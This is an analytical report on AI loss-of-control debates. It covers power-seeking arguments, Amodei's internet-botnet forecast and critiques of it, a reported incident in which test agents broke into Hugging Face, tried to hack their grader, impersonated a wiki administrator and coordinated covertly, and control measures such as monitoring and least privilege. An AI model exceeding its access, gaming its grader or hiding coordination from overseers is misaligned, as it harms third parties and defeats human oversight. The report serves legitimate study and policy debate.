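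Thorstad mainly objects to Bostrom's claim that agents are "likely to pursue" aims that are useful for their goals, because an aim can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An existential catastrophe would require behavior more extreme than robbery, with agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone. Thorstad finds that the theorems don't establish that agents would do this.

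The bank example also shows the limits of the objection. Most people don't rob banks, but enough do that banks need vaults. The argument requires only that some agents have the wrong goals, and developers run enormous numbers of agents. Still, bank robbers haven't taken over the world, partly because there are few of them and everyone else opposes them. Whether the same would be true of AI agents depends on whether their failures are independent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they are, because AI companies train their systems in broadly similar ways and the systems may therefore go wrong in similar ways at the same time.

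Thorstad also complains that the agents are supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the mathematics represents them as simple reward-seekers that could hardly weigh a moral reason. He cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. His criticism of the mathematics is fair but offers limited comfort, because an AI system could predict that people would call a break-in wrong and carry it out anyway. Thorstad himself treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions.

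Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about real AI systems, and he considers it a mistake to assume that a trained system pursues the reward it was trained on. Rewards shape a model's habits during training, but the model may end up pursuing something else, as the agent in the coin game did. That agent's goal came from the details of the training levels, not from a random draw.

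Real agents aren't optimal, but Turner's later work finds the same tendency in agents that settle for a good-enough outcome, agents that sample a few plans and take the best, and, under certain assumptions, some trained agents. This happens because changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards many different outcomes, most of which require it to keep running. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on perfect rationality, but developers' choices still determine which goal an agent gets.

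Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position. In the version of the argument he describes, a model trains on many different tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and so the model picks up a general habit of seeking power. He thinks some people mistake this "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof that disaster is inevitable. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically messier, with a range of humanlike personas absorbed from human writing.

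But Amodei still thinks the risk is real. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and he expects some of them to be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to a monstrous conclusion, or have a power-hungry personality. He considers none of this inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. His argument is harder to refute than Omohundro's because it doesn't depend on a particular mechanism. That also makes it less useful to defenders, who get no specific reason to expect rogue agents to go after computers.

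Omohundro's agents choose whatever is most likely to achieve their goal, so if they never regard anything as good enough, even a modest goal might justify seizing more machines for a tiny gain in certainty. The agents people use mostly work on tasks that end. Once such a task is nearly certain to succeed, a small drawback or a mild reluctance to break rules would outweigh whatever another thousand servers could add. Open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, are more worrying.

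The argument gives good reason to expect some agents to take some access or computing power when doing so helps them and little prevents it, but much weaker reason to expect agents to want all the computers they can reach.

### Amodei's forecast

By September 2026 Amodei was much more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet by building a lasting botnet, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported the essay on 12 September, so Amodei's window runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027.

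Amodei's forecast is narrower than some of the headlines about it. He describes a worry about what a swarm could do if agents became much more capable than those of July but stayed about as misaligned. The forecast doesn't apply if developers' safety work improves as quickly as their models. The damage he describes would be less than the $1 trillion that Carlsmith gives as an example of high-impact power-seeking, and Carlsmith's argument also requires the problem to grow until humanity has permanently lost power. Amodei does expect the scale of possible damage to keep increasing if models become more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

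He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become better at helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which he says agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He admits that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks the incident matters because it showed how the agents behave when they are able to do such things, and he expects later agents to be able to do far more.

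The July agents' behaviour fits the old argument in some respects. Cotra explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents had already found a general way to cheat on their test. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer that would help them fool it. Access to another company's servers was an instrumental goal several steps removed from the assigned task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), lists instrumental convergence among the main findings and identifies a clear secondary motive to gain general knowledge and capability.

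Unlike the chess robot, several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, because the results would help the others. Self-preservation is only an instrumental goal, so an agent has little reason to protect its own run if others can carry on the work. People trying to remove such a swarm might find that individual agents hardly resist, but that the swarm as a whole is hardly easier to remove.

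Amodei's forecast is more persuasive about what agents will be able to do than about what they will try to do. The July incident doesn't show why a swarm would want the whole internet, because fooling a scorer takes only some information and computing power, and the agents had a limited set of targets. To build a persistent botnet, a swarm would need a goal that outlasts the test, or a task for which a huge number of machines is useful. Amodei's earlier essay suggests that a model might acquire such a goal through a strange persona or a badly generalised habit, but the incident didn't demonstrate this.

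Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, describes a different route, in which AI would first take over the AI company. She wrote in late August that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the July attack felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the same passage.

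In that sentence, Cotra was comparing incidents by how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived. She was not estimating a 50% chance of a takeover. She thought another jump of the same size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. On 30 August she expanded the explanation and wrote that leading agents would probably be able to set one up within six months. The deployment could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while staff handed more and more work to the compromised systems. By then governments might also depend on those systems, which would give the swarm access to real force.

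The estimate "more than 50% of the way" isn't very informative, because nobody knows how long the way is or whether the second half is harder. The route deserves more attention, because a swarm inside an AI company wouldn't need to steal machines from thousands of owners. The company would already be supplying the computing power. Platformer points out that, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters in mid-July. Cotra notes that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, so it's unclear how well they could have hidden.

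Security specialists were less convinced by the botnet forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that experts doubted it was feasible. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted Vishal Misra, a computing professor, who blamed extremely lax sandboxes.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wants AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He calls this "pacing the frontier" and says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

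His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading AI company gives an outside team, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares this to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this part on its own.
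- **Coordination among democracies.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

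Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. Models then couldn't act as coherent agents, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in informative ways, so researchers could make good use of a pause. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

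Platformer reports that Amodei was among nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies who had called on the US government in July to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Some investors replied that the leading companies were using such calls to get regulation written in their favour. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate his competitors, although his plan would also slow his own company.

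The timetable is a bigger problem for the plan. Amodei allows the steps to happen in any order, but a company can arrange only the evaluators by itself. Evaluators can report a dangerous swarm, but they can't slow a rival's progress. Limits across the industry would need government help, and a global agreement would need governments that distrust one another to settle on how to check compliance. Amodei forecasts that governments might have as little as six months.

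## The case that the failures are poor security and a takeover is far-fetched

Many security professionals accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but think Amodei's forecast is wrong. In their view, the break-in shows how badly OpenAI secured its tests and reveals little about whether agents could take over the internet. Their objections are largely independent, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

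### Negligence and training

Vishal Misra, the Columbia University professor who blamed lax sandboxes, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said no security engineer would ever have let that system run. The agents' teamwork had alarmed many people, but Misra explained that OpenAI had rewarded them for communicating with each other. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the hack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

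In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident".

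The dispute has legal consequences because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the test environment and management's decisions risk giving OpenAI a defence.

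Misra's point about training is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI presumably never meant to reward break-ins at other companies, so if training produced them, it rewarded something other than what OpenAI wanted, which is how a misspecified objective leads to goal divergence. An agent that has learned to cheat this way will probably still try in a better sandbox, though it may not succeed.

Poor security may not fully explain the difference between the two models OpenAI was testing in parallel on 898 hacking puzzles. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay that is sceptical of the rogue AI story, reports that about 95% of the agents involved came from an unreleased internal model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless the internal model also accounted for nearly all the runs, something about it made the behaviour more likely.

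The charge of negligence holds up better. A common reply is that other organisations had incidents too, but this doesn't excuse OpenAI, since several organisations can be careless at once. Anthropic's break-ins involved three models, which Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, names as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal test model. UK AISI also had incidents. Together, these cases suggest that outsiders can't rely on developers and evaluators to contain their agents, even though these organisations know more about the danger than almost anyone.

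The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes produce no matter how hard people try to prevent them. If the July break-in was an accident of this kind, better engineering would make such events rarer but would not eliminate them, and Khlaaf's "perfectly" is too strong.

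More capable agents wouldn't weaken the case for holding companies responsible, because a company that runs a more dangerous agent has more reason to take care. The claim that ordinary security would have been enough depends much more on what agents can do now. OpenAI's agents found one previously unknown flaw in July, and every sandbox complex enough to be useful probably has others like it, so a sandbox that would have held those agents might not hold their successors.

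### What "taking over the internet" would mean

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet runs on many different networks and technologies, and a flaw in one make of phone, for example, usually won't help an attacker break into a bank's mainframe. Taking over everything would require a huge number of different attacks, and the attacker would have to keep replacing them as owners fixed their systems.

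Dhamani added that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. It could mean at least three things, and the variety of networks protects much better against some of them than others.

| Possible meaning | What agents would need | Protection from variety |
|---|---|---|
| Control of every connected device | Working attacks on almost every kind of hardware and software | Very strong |
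| A lasting botnet on a large share of ordinary computers | Flaws in a few common systems, and ways to return after owners clean their machines | Moderate |
| The ability to disrupt services that most people depend on | Access to a few widely used suppliers | Weak |

Amodei's forecast mixes these meanings. His phrase "the entire internet" suggests control of every device, but the persistent botnet he describes is closer to the second meaning. The third could be enough to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a swarm controlled 5% of the world's computers in September 2027, people could still disagree about whether he had been right.

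The best reply to Dhamani comes from other security professionals, who think a swarm could do enormous harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

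There is good evidence that much depends on a few suppliers. In 2024 a cybersecurity company accidentally sent out a faulty software update that grounded flights, took some financial companies and news outlets offline, and disrupted hospitals around the world, as Ortutay recounts. The affected organisations had little in common except that supplier. But nobody gained control of their computers, and the supplier wanted to help them recover. The outage shows how far damage can spread from one company, but not how hard it would be for agents to break into such a company, or to stay in its systems once its staff were looking for them.

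*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also attacked a software repository, a site from which programmers download shared code, and tried to upload malicious software to it. Access to such a site could in principle give an attacker a route into many organisations at once.

Variety also protects the internet as a whole better than it protects its weaker parts. A hospital that can't access its records gains little if most other networks still work. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences against such attacks, while schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to do the same.

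Dhamani's question about meaning will remain just as valid however capable agents become, but her point about variety will probably weaken. Variety protects people now partly because human experts are few and need time to learn an unfamiliar system. If thousands of agents could each study a different system at once, these limits would matter less. Separate ownership would still help, because one administrator's mistake wouldn't expose everyone else, and some of the other administrators would notice the attack.

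### Models and computing as a point of control

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, makes a more practical objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its owner hijacks other people's devices and uses their electricity. A swarm of AI agents also needs an AI model and enough computing power to run it. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, nobody can cut it off from the model, but someone still has to pay for the computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee told Sabin.

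The July incident supports this up to a point. The agents reached the internet, but as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, the model behind them kept running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore have ended the attack by stopping the runs. John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told Ortutay that an internet takeover is unlikely anytime soon, partly because today's smartest models need massive data centres and very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them.

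Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, replied that an agent could find its own hardware, for example by contacting a cloud computing company and arranging to run there. "They can't unplug you," he said, because the agent would be paying its own bills, or whoever was paying wouldn't know it was there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money.

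Aguirre's scenario requires an agent to obtain a copy of its model, or access to another one that is good enough, which the July agents didn't do. Renting a server only gives the agent somewhere to run a program. The agent could steal a copy of its model or use an open-weight one. Criminals already use open-weight models, and Anthropic told Sabin that it had seen malicious users switch to them after running into Claude's safeguards.

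A more serious weakness in Lee's argument is that a swarm wouldn't have to run a model on every machine it controlled. It could use a model to find flaws and write ordinary malicious software, which could then spread using little computing power. Researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Cutting off the models wouldn't necessarily stop such a worm once it was released, but it would still help defenders by preventing the swarm from adapting the worm to their response.

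A point of control also works only if someone uses it, and in July nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the agents in real time.

Of the objections, Lee's argument is the most useful to people planning defences, because they can act on it. Model providers can look for unusual activity, and cloud companies can check who is renting large amounts of computing power. But the argument depends heavily on present limits. If much smaller models became capable enough, or if developers released the weights of the most capable ones, far more computers could host a swarm, and no single company could cut it off.

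### The missing steps

Amodei gave few details about the idea of a malicious swarm, which Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called "far-fetched". Notch objected mostly to the reasoning, telling Sabin that people can come up with endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates" or explain how the idea would become reality.

Amodei doesn't explain what would give the swarm a motive that outlasts its task, what computers it would use to run its model, how it would get into so many different systems or why their owners couldn't remove it. Any of these steps could fail. He may have left out technical details to avoid helping attackers, but he could have described the steps in general terms.

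The usual reply is that an attack can succeed even if nobody described it beforehand. Cotra, who knows more than most people about how AI agents misbehave, titled her post on the July incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In June, a step-by-step account of how a test of hacking skills would lead hundreds of agents to cooperate in attacking another company would probably have seemed implausible.

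This is a good reason to prepare for attacks that nobody has described, but not to believe a particular date, because the same reasoning would support almost any frightening story. Notch seems to be right that the forecast of six to twelve months needs more support than Amodei gave it.

His complaint doesn't apply to everyone who worries about rogue agents. Carlsmith set out six premises, and *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* describes how its agents get money, computing power and copies of themselves. Some of those steps are doubtful, but readers can at least see which ones. Better agents would make several of them more likely, but Amodei's argument would still be missing steps.

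### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known general theory behind views like these in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

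Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control separates capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. The worry, as they describe it, is that rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that this power leads to a loss of control. They expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, so people must either keep capable systems from gaining that power or keep powerful systems under control. In their account, those who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on limiting power and try to align systems that will become powerful anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power capable systems acquire.

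This directly answers the argument that agents with diverging goals will seize computers. Even if an agent would benefit from more servers and would try to get them, its success would depend on what people let it reach.

Having a person approve every action is too slow for most purposes, they argue, and tends to turn that person into a rubber stamp. Relying on alignment leaves the safety decisions to the AI system. They favour the many safeguards between these extremes:

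- Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access it needs for its task.
- Monitoring alerts people when a system departs from its expected behaviour, so they can step in when it matters.
- Alongside circuit breakers, fail-safes return a system to a safe state when it malfunctions.
- Designers can make actions reversible, so people can undo a mistake.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

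They also want defences outside the AI system. Hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity protect against both human criminals and rogue agents, so defenders can start without first determining an agent's goals.

With this approach, several imperfect safeguards can add up to a very good one. If a company has three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 100, and they fail independently, only one in a million gets past all three. But if whatever gets past one safeguard also gets past the others, one in 100 gets through. Engineers can often keep failures fairly independent in machines that break by chance. That is harder with an agent that searches for weaknesses, and it gets harder as the agent gets better at searching.

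Persuasion could defeat several safeguards at once. An agent that could talk an administrator into granting it access, for example, wouldn't have to get around least privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they wrote that control would be much more tractable if fears of superhuman persuasion were unfounded. This prediction is one of the more vulnerable parts of their theory.

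Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because they think more research could show that the risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in the same sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. A risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large, so the label doesn't show that people should worry less.

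They also argue that companies would weed out dangerous systems before trusting them with anything important. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it, and they would never give it a more important job. The July incident exposed a gap in this argument. OpenAI's agents did fail during testing, as the argument implies they would, but the test itself harmed another company.

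### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Kapoor and Narayanan applied their theory to the summer's incidents. They agreed with security professionals that OpenAI had not adequately protected its systems and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but disagreed that 30-year-old methods would be enough from now on. They wrote that controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and that developers will manage it as capabilities advance only if they invest enough in it.

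They disagree with many safety researchers mainly about how to spend additional money. They expect it to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment, because companies had neglected control methods that already existed. They also want to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and to set standards for how these companies are run. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously, and think it plausible that more capable agents will give attackers the advantage over defenders.

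Kapoor and Narayanan also listed their own mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI progress is, which led them to underestimate how fast AI could advance in fields such as cybersecurity.

They think their "continuity hypothesis" has also held up well. The hypothesis is roughly that AI's effects grow gradually enough for people to see problems coming. Agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. This is encouraging, but people only hear about the agents that get caught. Public warning also depends on companies disclosing what they find. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months before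 the story came out that its agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board. Some of those agents had impersonated one of the site's administrators.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that the theory is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the theory. The reply also argues that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than the theory allows for. This disagreement is partly about scope, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent, and they decline to predict what would come after the world of advanced AI they envision. Their case for control therefore offers little guidance to anyone who expects AI systems to become much more capable than people assisted by AI.

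Even without superintelligence, the theory relies on companies wanting to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that companies would always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which makes the work harder for people to follow. They expected the dangers to limit this, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI research leans too far towards replacing human workers, partly because of economic incentives. The same incentives could lead companies to remove the people who supervise their agents, especially if the agents rarely make visible mistakes.

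## The case that people hand control over step by step

An organisation could lose control of its AI agents even if none of them broke a rule. Its staff would only have to delegate the work, then the checking and finally the decisions, until nobody could supervise the agents or reverse what they had decided. Better sandboxes wouldn't prevent this, because the agents would have permission for everything they did.

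AI companies have probably gone furthest in handing control to AI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

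Each time people hand some control to AI agents, handing over more becomes more tempting. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If this wait were the only thing slowing a project down, removing it would make the project five times as fast.

These figures measure delegation, not loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and can't realistically regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* goes further and argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. The 26% figure would be alarming if Anthropic's staff could no longer take the work back, but it doesn't show whether they can.

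### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to whole societies. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

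If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would need public support even less. People's deliberate influence would then weaken too. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work, and voters can't easily judge policies that AI systems write and only AI systems understand.

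Competition drives people to hand control to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Using one institution to correct another can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still eat, but they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if no AI system seeks power and each one meets the goal someone set for it. They think the drift could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They suggest ways to measure it, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, or how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

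### Would people let it happen?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that people don't need wages to stay powerful. They would still own the companies and computers, so they would receive the income, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. Power would likely end up concentrated in a few people. The post doubts that the leaders of the main countries and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people with truthful AI advisers, would compete so fiercely that they all lost power. Its guess is that such a loss of power, even though the technical problem of alignment had been solved, is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

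This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is little comfort to most people, who don't run a country or an AI company. People can also keep formal ownership after they lose real influence. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he doesn't decide how to spend them. But kings lost much of their power through civil wars and revolutions, so the loss was obvious at the time.

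One of the paper's authors replied to a related criticism in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a LessWrong discussion. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, these representatives might fail to agree on things that would benefit everyone. In an arms race, for example, cleverer diplomats might find a settlement or just get better at making threats they can't back out of. The author is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

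Delegation could also be good for people. The Alignment Forum post argues that aligned AI might make better decisions than selfish and often incompetent humans, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. That may be right, but people would first have to establish that the AI was aligned. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

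AI systems could also help people supervise other AI systems. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay, points out that nobody can hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by burying it in a huge number of documents. The essay also argues that current models fail in ways related to their task and don't secretly pursue unrelated goals, so a monitor is unlikely to conspire with the model it watches. OpenAI's agents did cooperate with one another in July, but they were working on similar tasks, and none was supposed to supervise the others. The essay's guess is still that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many problems with no single culprit.

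The sociological objection is that people who expect to lose their jobs or influence resist by forming movements and demanding new laws. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, so they show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives.

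Kulveit and colleagues' scenario seems to involve too little resistance. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, such as their labour. They also have to notice a change to resist it, and few people know or care who chose the settings of their local phone mast.

### How telephone networks delegate

Telecommunications companies have an official ladder for handing work to software. The TM Forum, an industry association, divides network autonomy into six levels.

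| Level | Name | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Run the network themselves |
| 1 | Assisted | Make the decisions, while software carries out repetitive tasks |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Analyse problems and decide, while software runs some parts of the network |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Share the analysis and some decisions with software |
| 4 | High autonomy | Set aims and policies, and handle exceptions |
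| 5 | Full autonomy | Nothing routine, in any service or situation |

In 2025 the industry was starting to move beyond levels 2 and 3, according to *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (2025). *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026), a proposal for the next generation of mobile networks, aims for level 4, with staff setting policies and thresholds for exceptions instead of approving each decision. *6G* (2026), which appears to be a later version of the same paper, adds that operators should have "a tested ability to halt and recover". Testing is important because an off switch that nobody has tried may not work when people need it.

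The higher levels rely on intent-based management. An operator states an aim, such as using less energy without slowing down video calls, and software chooses the settings. *IntAgent* (2026) describes this as moving the focus from configuration to goals. This makes networks easier to run, but it also makes the wrong objective easier to specify. An engineer who switches off a particular mast has to think about that mast, whereas one who asks for lower energy use might not know which masts the software will switch off. The mobile industry's standards include a check that an intent is feasible, but a feasible intent can still have severe side effects.

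In each cycle of a control loop, the software collects measurements, makes a decision, sends a command and observes the result. Open RAN, a design for the radio part of a mobile network, lets operators install control apps from different suppliers. Its slower controller works on timescales above about one second, and its faster one typically between 10 milliseconds and one second (Li, Li and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). A loop that runs every 100 milliseconds produces 36,000 decisions an hour.

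Nobody could approve every decision a network makes, but that alone is no reason for alarm, since phone networks have made some decisions automatically for decades. The attempt to let language models interpret the operator's aims and make some of the decisions is new. Li and colleagues reviewed 139 groups of papers about this kind of software. In 50 of them, researchers claimed that their system was fast enough for a control loop or a time limit, but only four of those 50 had measurements that supported the claim. In one of Li and colleagues' own tests, a system met a 10-second limit for every request that arrived alone. When about five requests arrived per second and formed a queue, it missed the limit for all of them. Language models may therefore be used in slower control loops well before the fastest ones.

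### An illustration: saving energy and losing emergency calls

This hypothetical example expands on one by Sharma (2026), an Ericsson researcher, in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*.

1. An operator tells its network software to reduce energy use.
2. An energy-saving app finds a rural cell, the area that one set of radio equipment covers, with no traffic.
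3. The app orders the cell to switch off. The command is valid, so the network carries it out.
4. Energy use falls, and by the measure the operator chose, the app has done well.
5. Someone nearby has an accident. The cell was the only one providing emergency coverage there, and the call fails.

The app read the traffic correctly and did what the operator asked. The operator also wanted emergency calls to work, but hadn't included that in the stated aim.

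More traffic data wouldn't help much. If people make one five-minute emergency call a month through this cell, it carries no emergency traffic more than 99.9% of the time, and on almost any night its traffic looks like that of a cell nobody needs. In many countries, phones can place emergency calls through any available network, so the danger would be greatest where no other company has coverage.

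*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) calls the underlying problem "metric fixation", in which software maximises a number and neglects what it was supposed to represent. The tutorial presents AI agents as the solution because they can reason about an operator's broader goals. A good agent might well ask whether the cell served emergencies. But an operator that relied on this would be trusting the agent to fill in what the instruction left out.

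Sharma writes that no standard step checks an AI system's output before it becomes a network action, and proposes giving each decision a risk score of up to 21. With the default weights, an agent acting on its own would score 9 for deactivating an ordinary broadband cell and 12 for deactivating the emergency cell, assuming the operator could restore either immediately. Both scores require a second, independent check, which could be as simple as a rule against switching off the last cell with emergency coverage. Such a rule would solve this problem with little effort, but only because someone had anticipated it.

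### What researchers have tested

Researchers have mostly studied conflicts between apps that each do their own job properly. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) considers four such apps, which prevent dropped connections, spread the load between cells, adjust coverage and save energy. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026), researchers ran an energy-saving app against one that maximised data speeds. The energy-saving app kept removing radio capacity while the other kept adding it.

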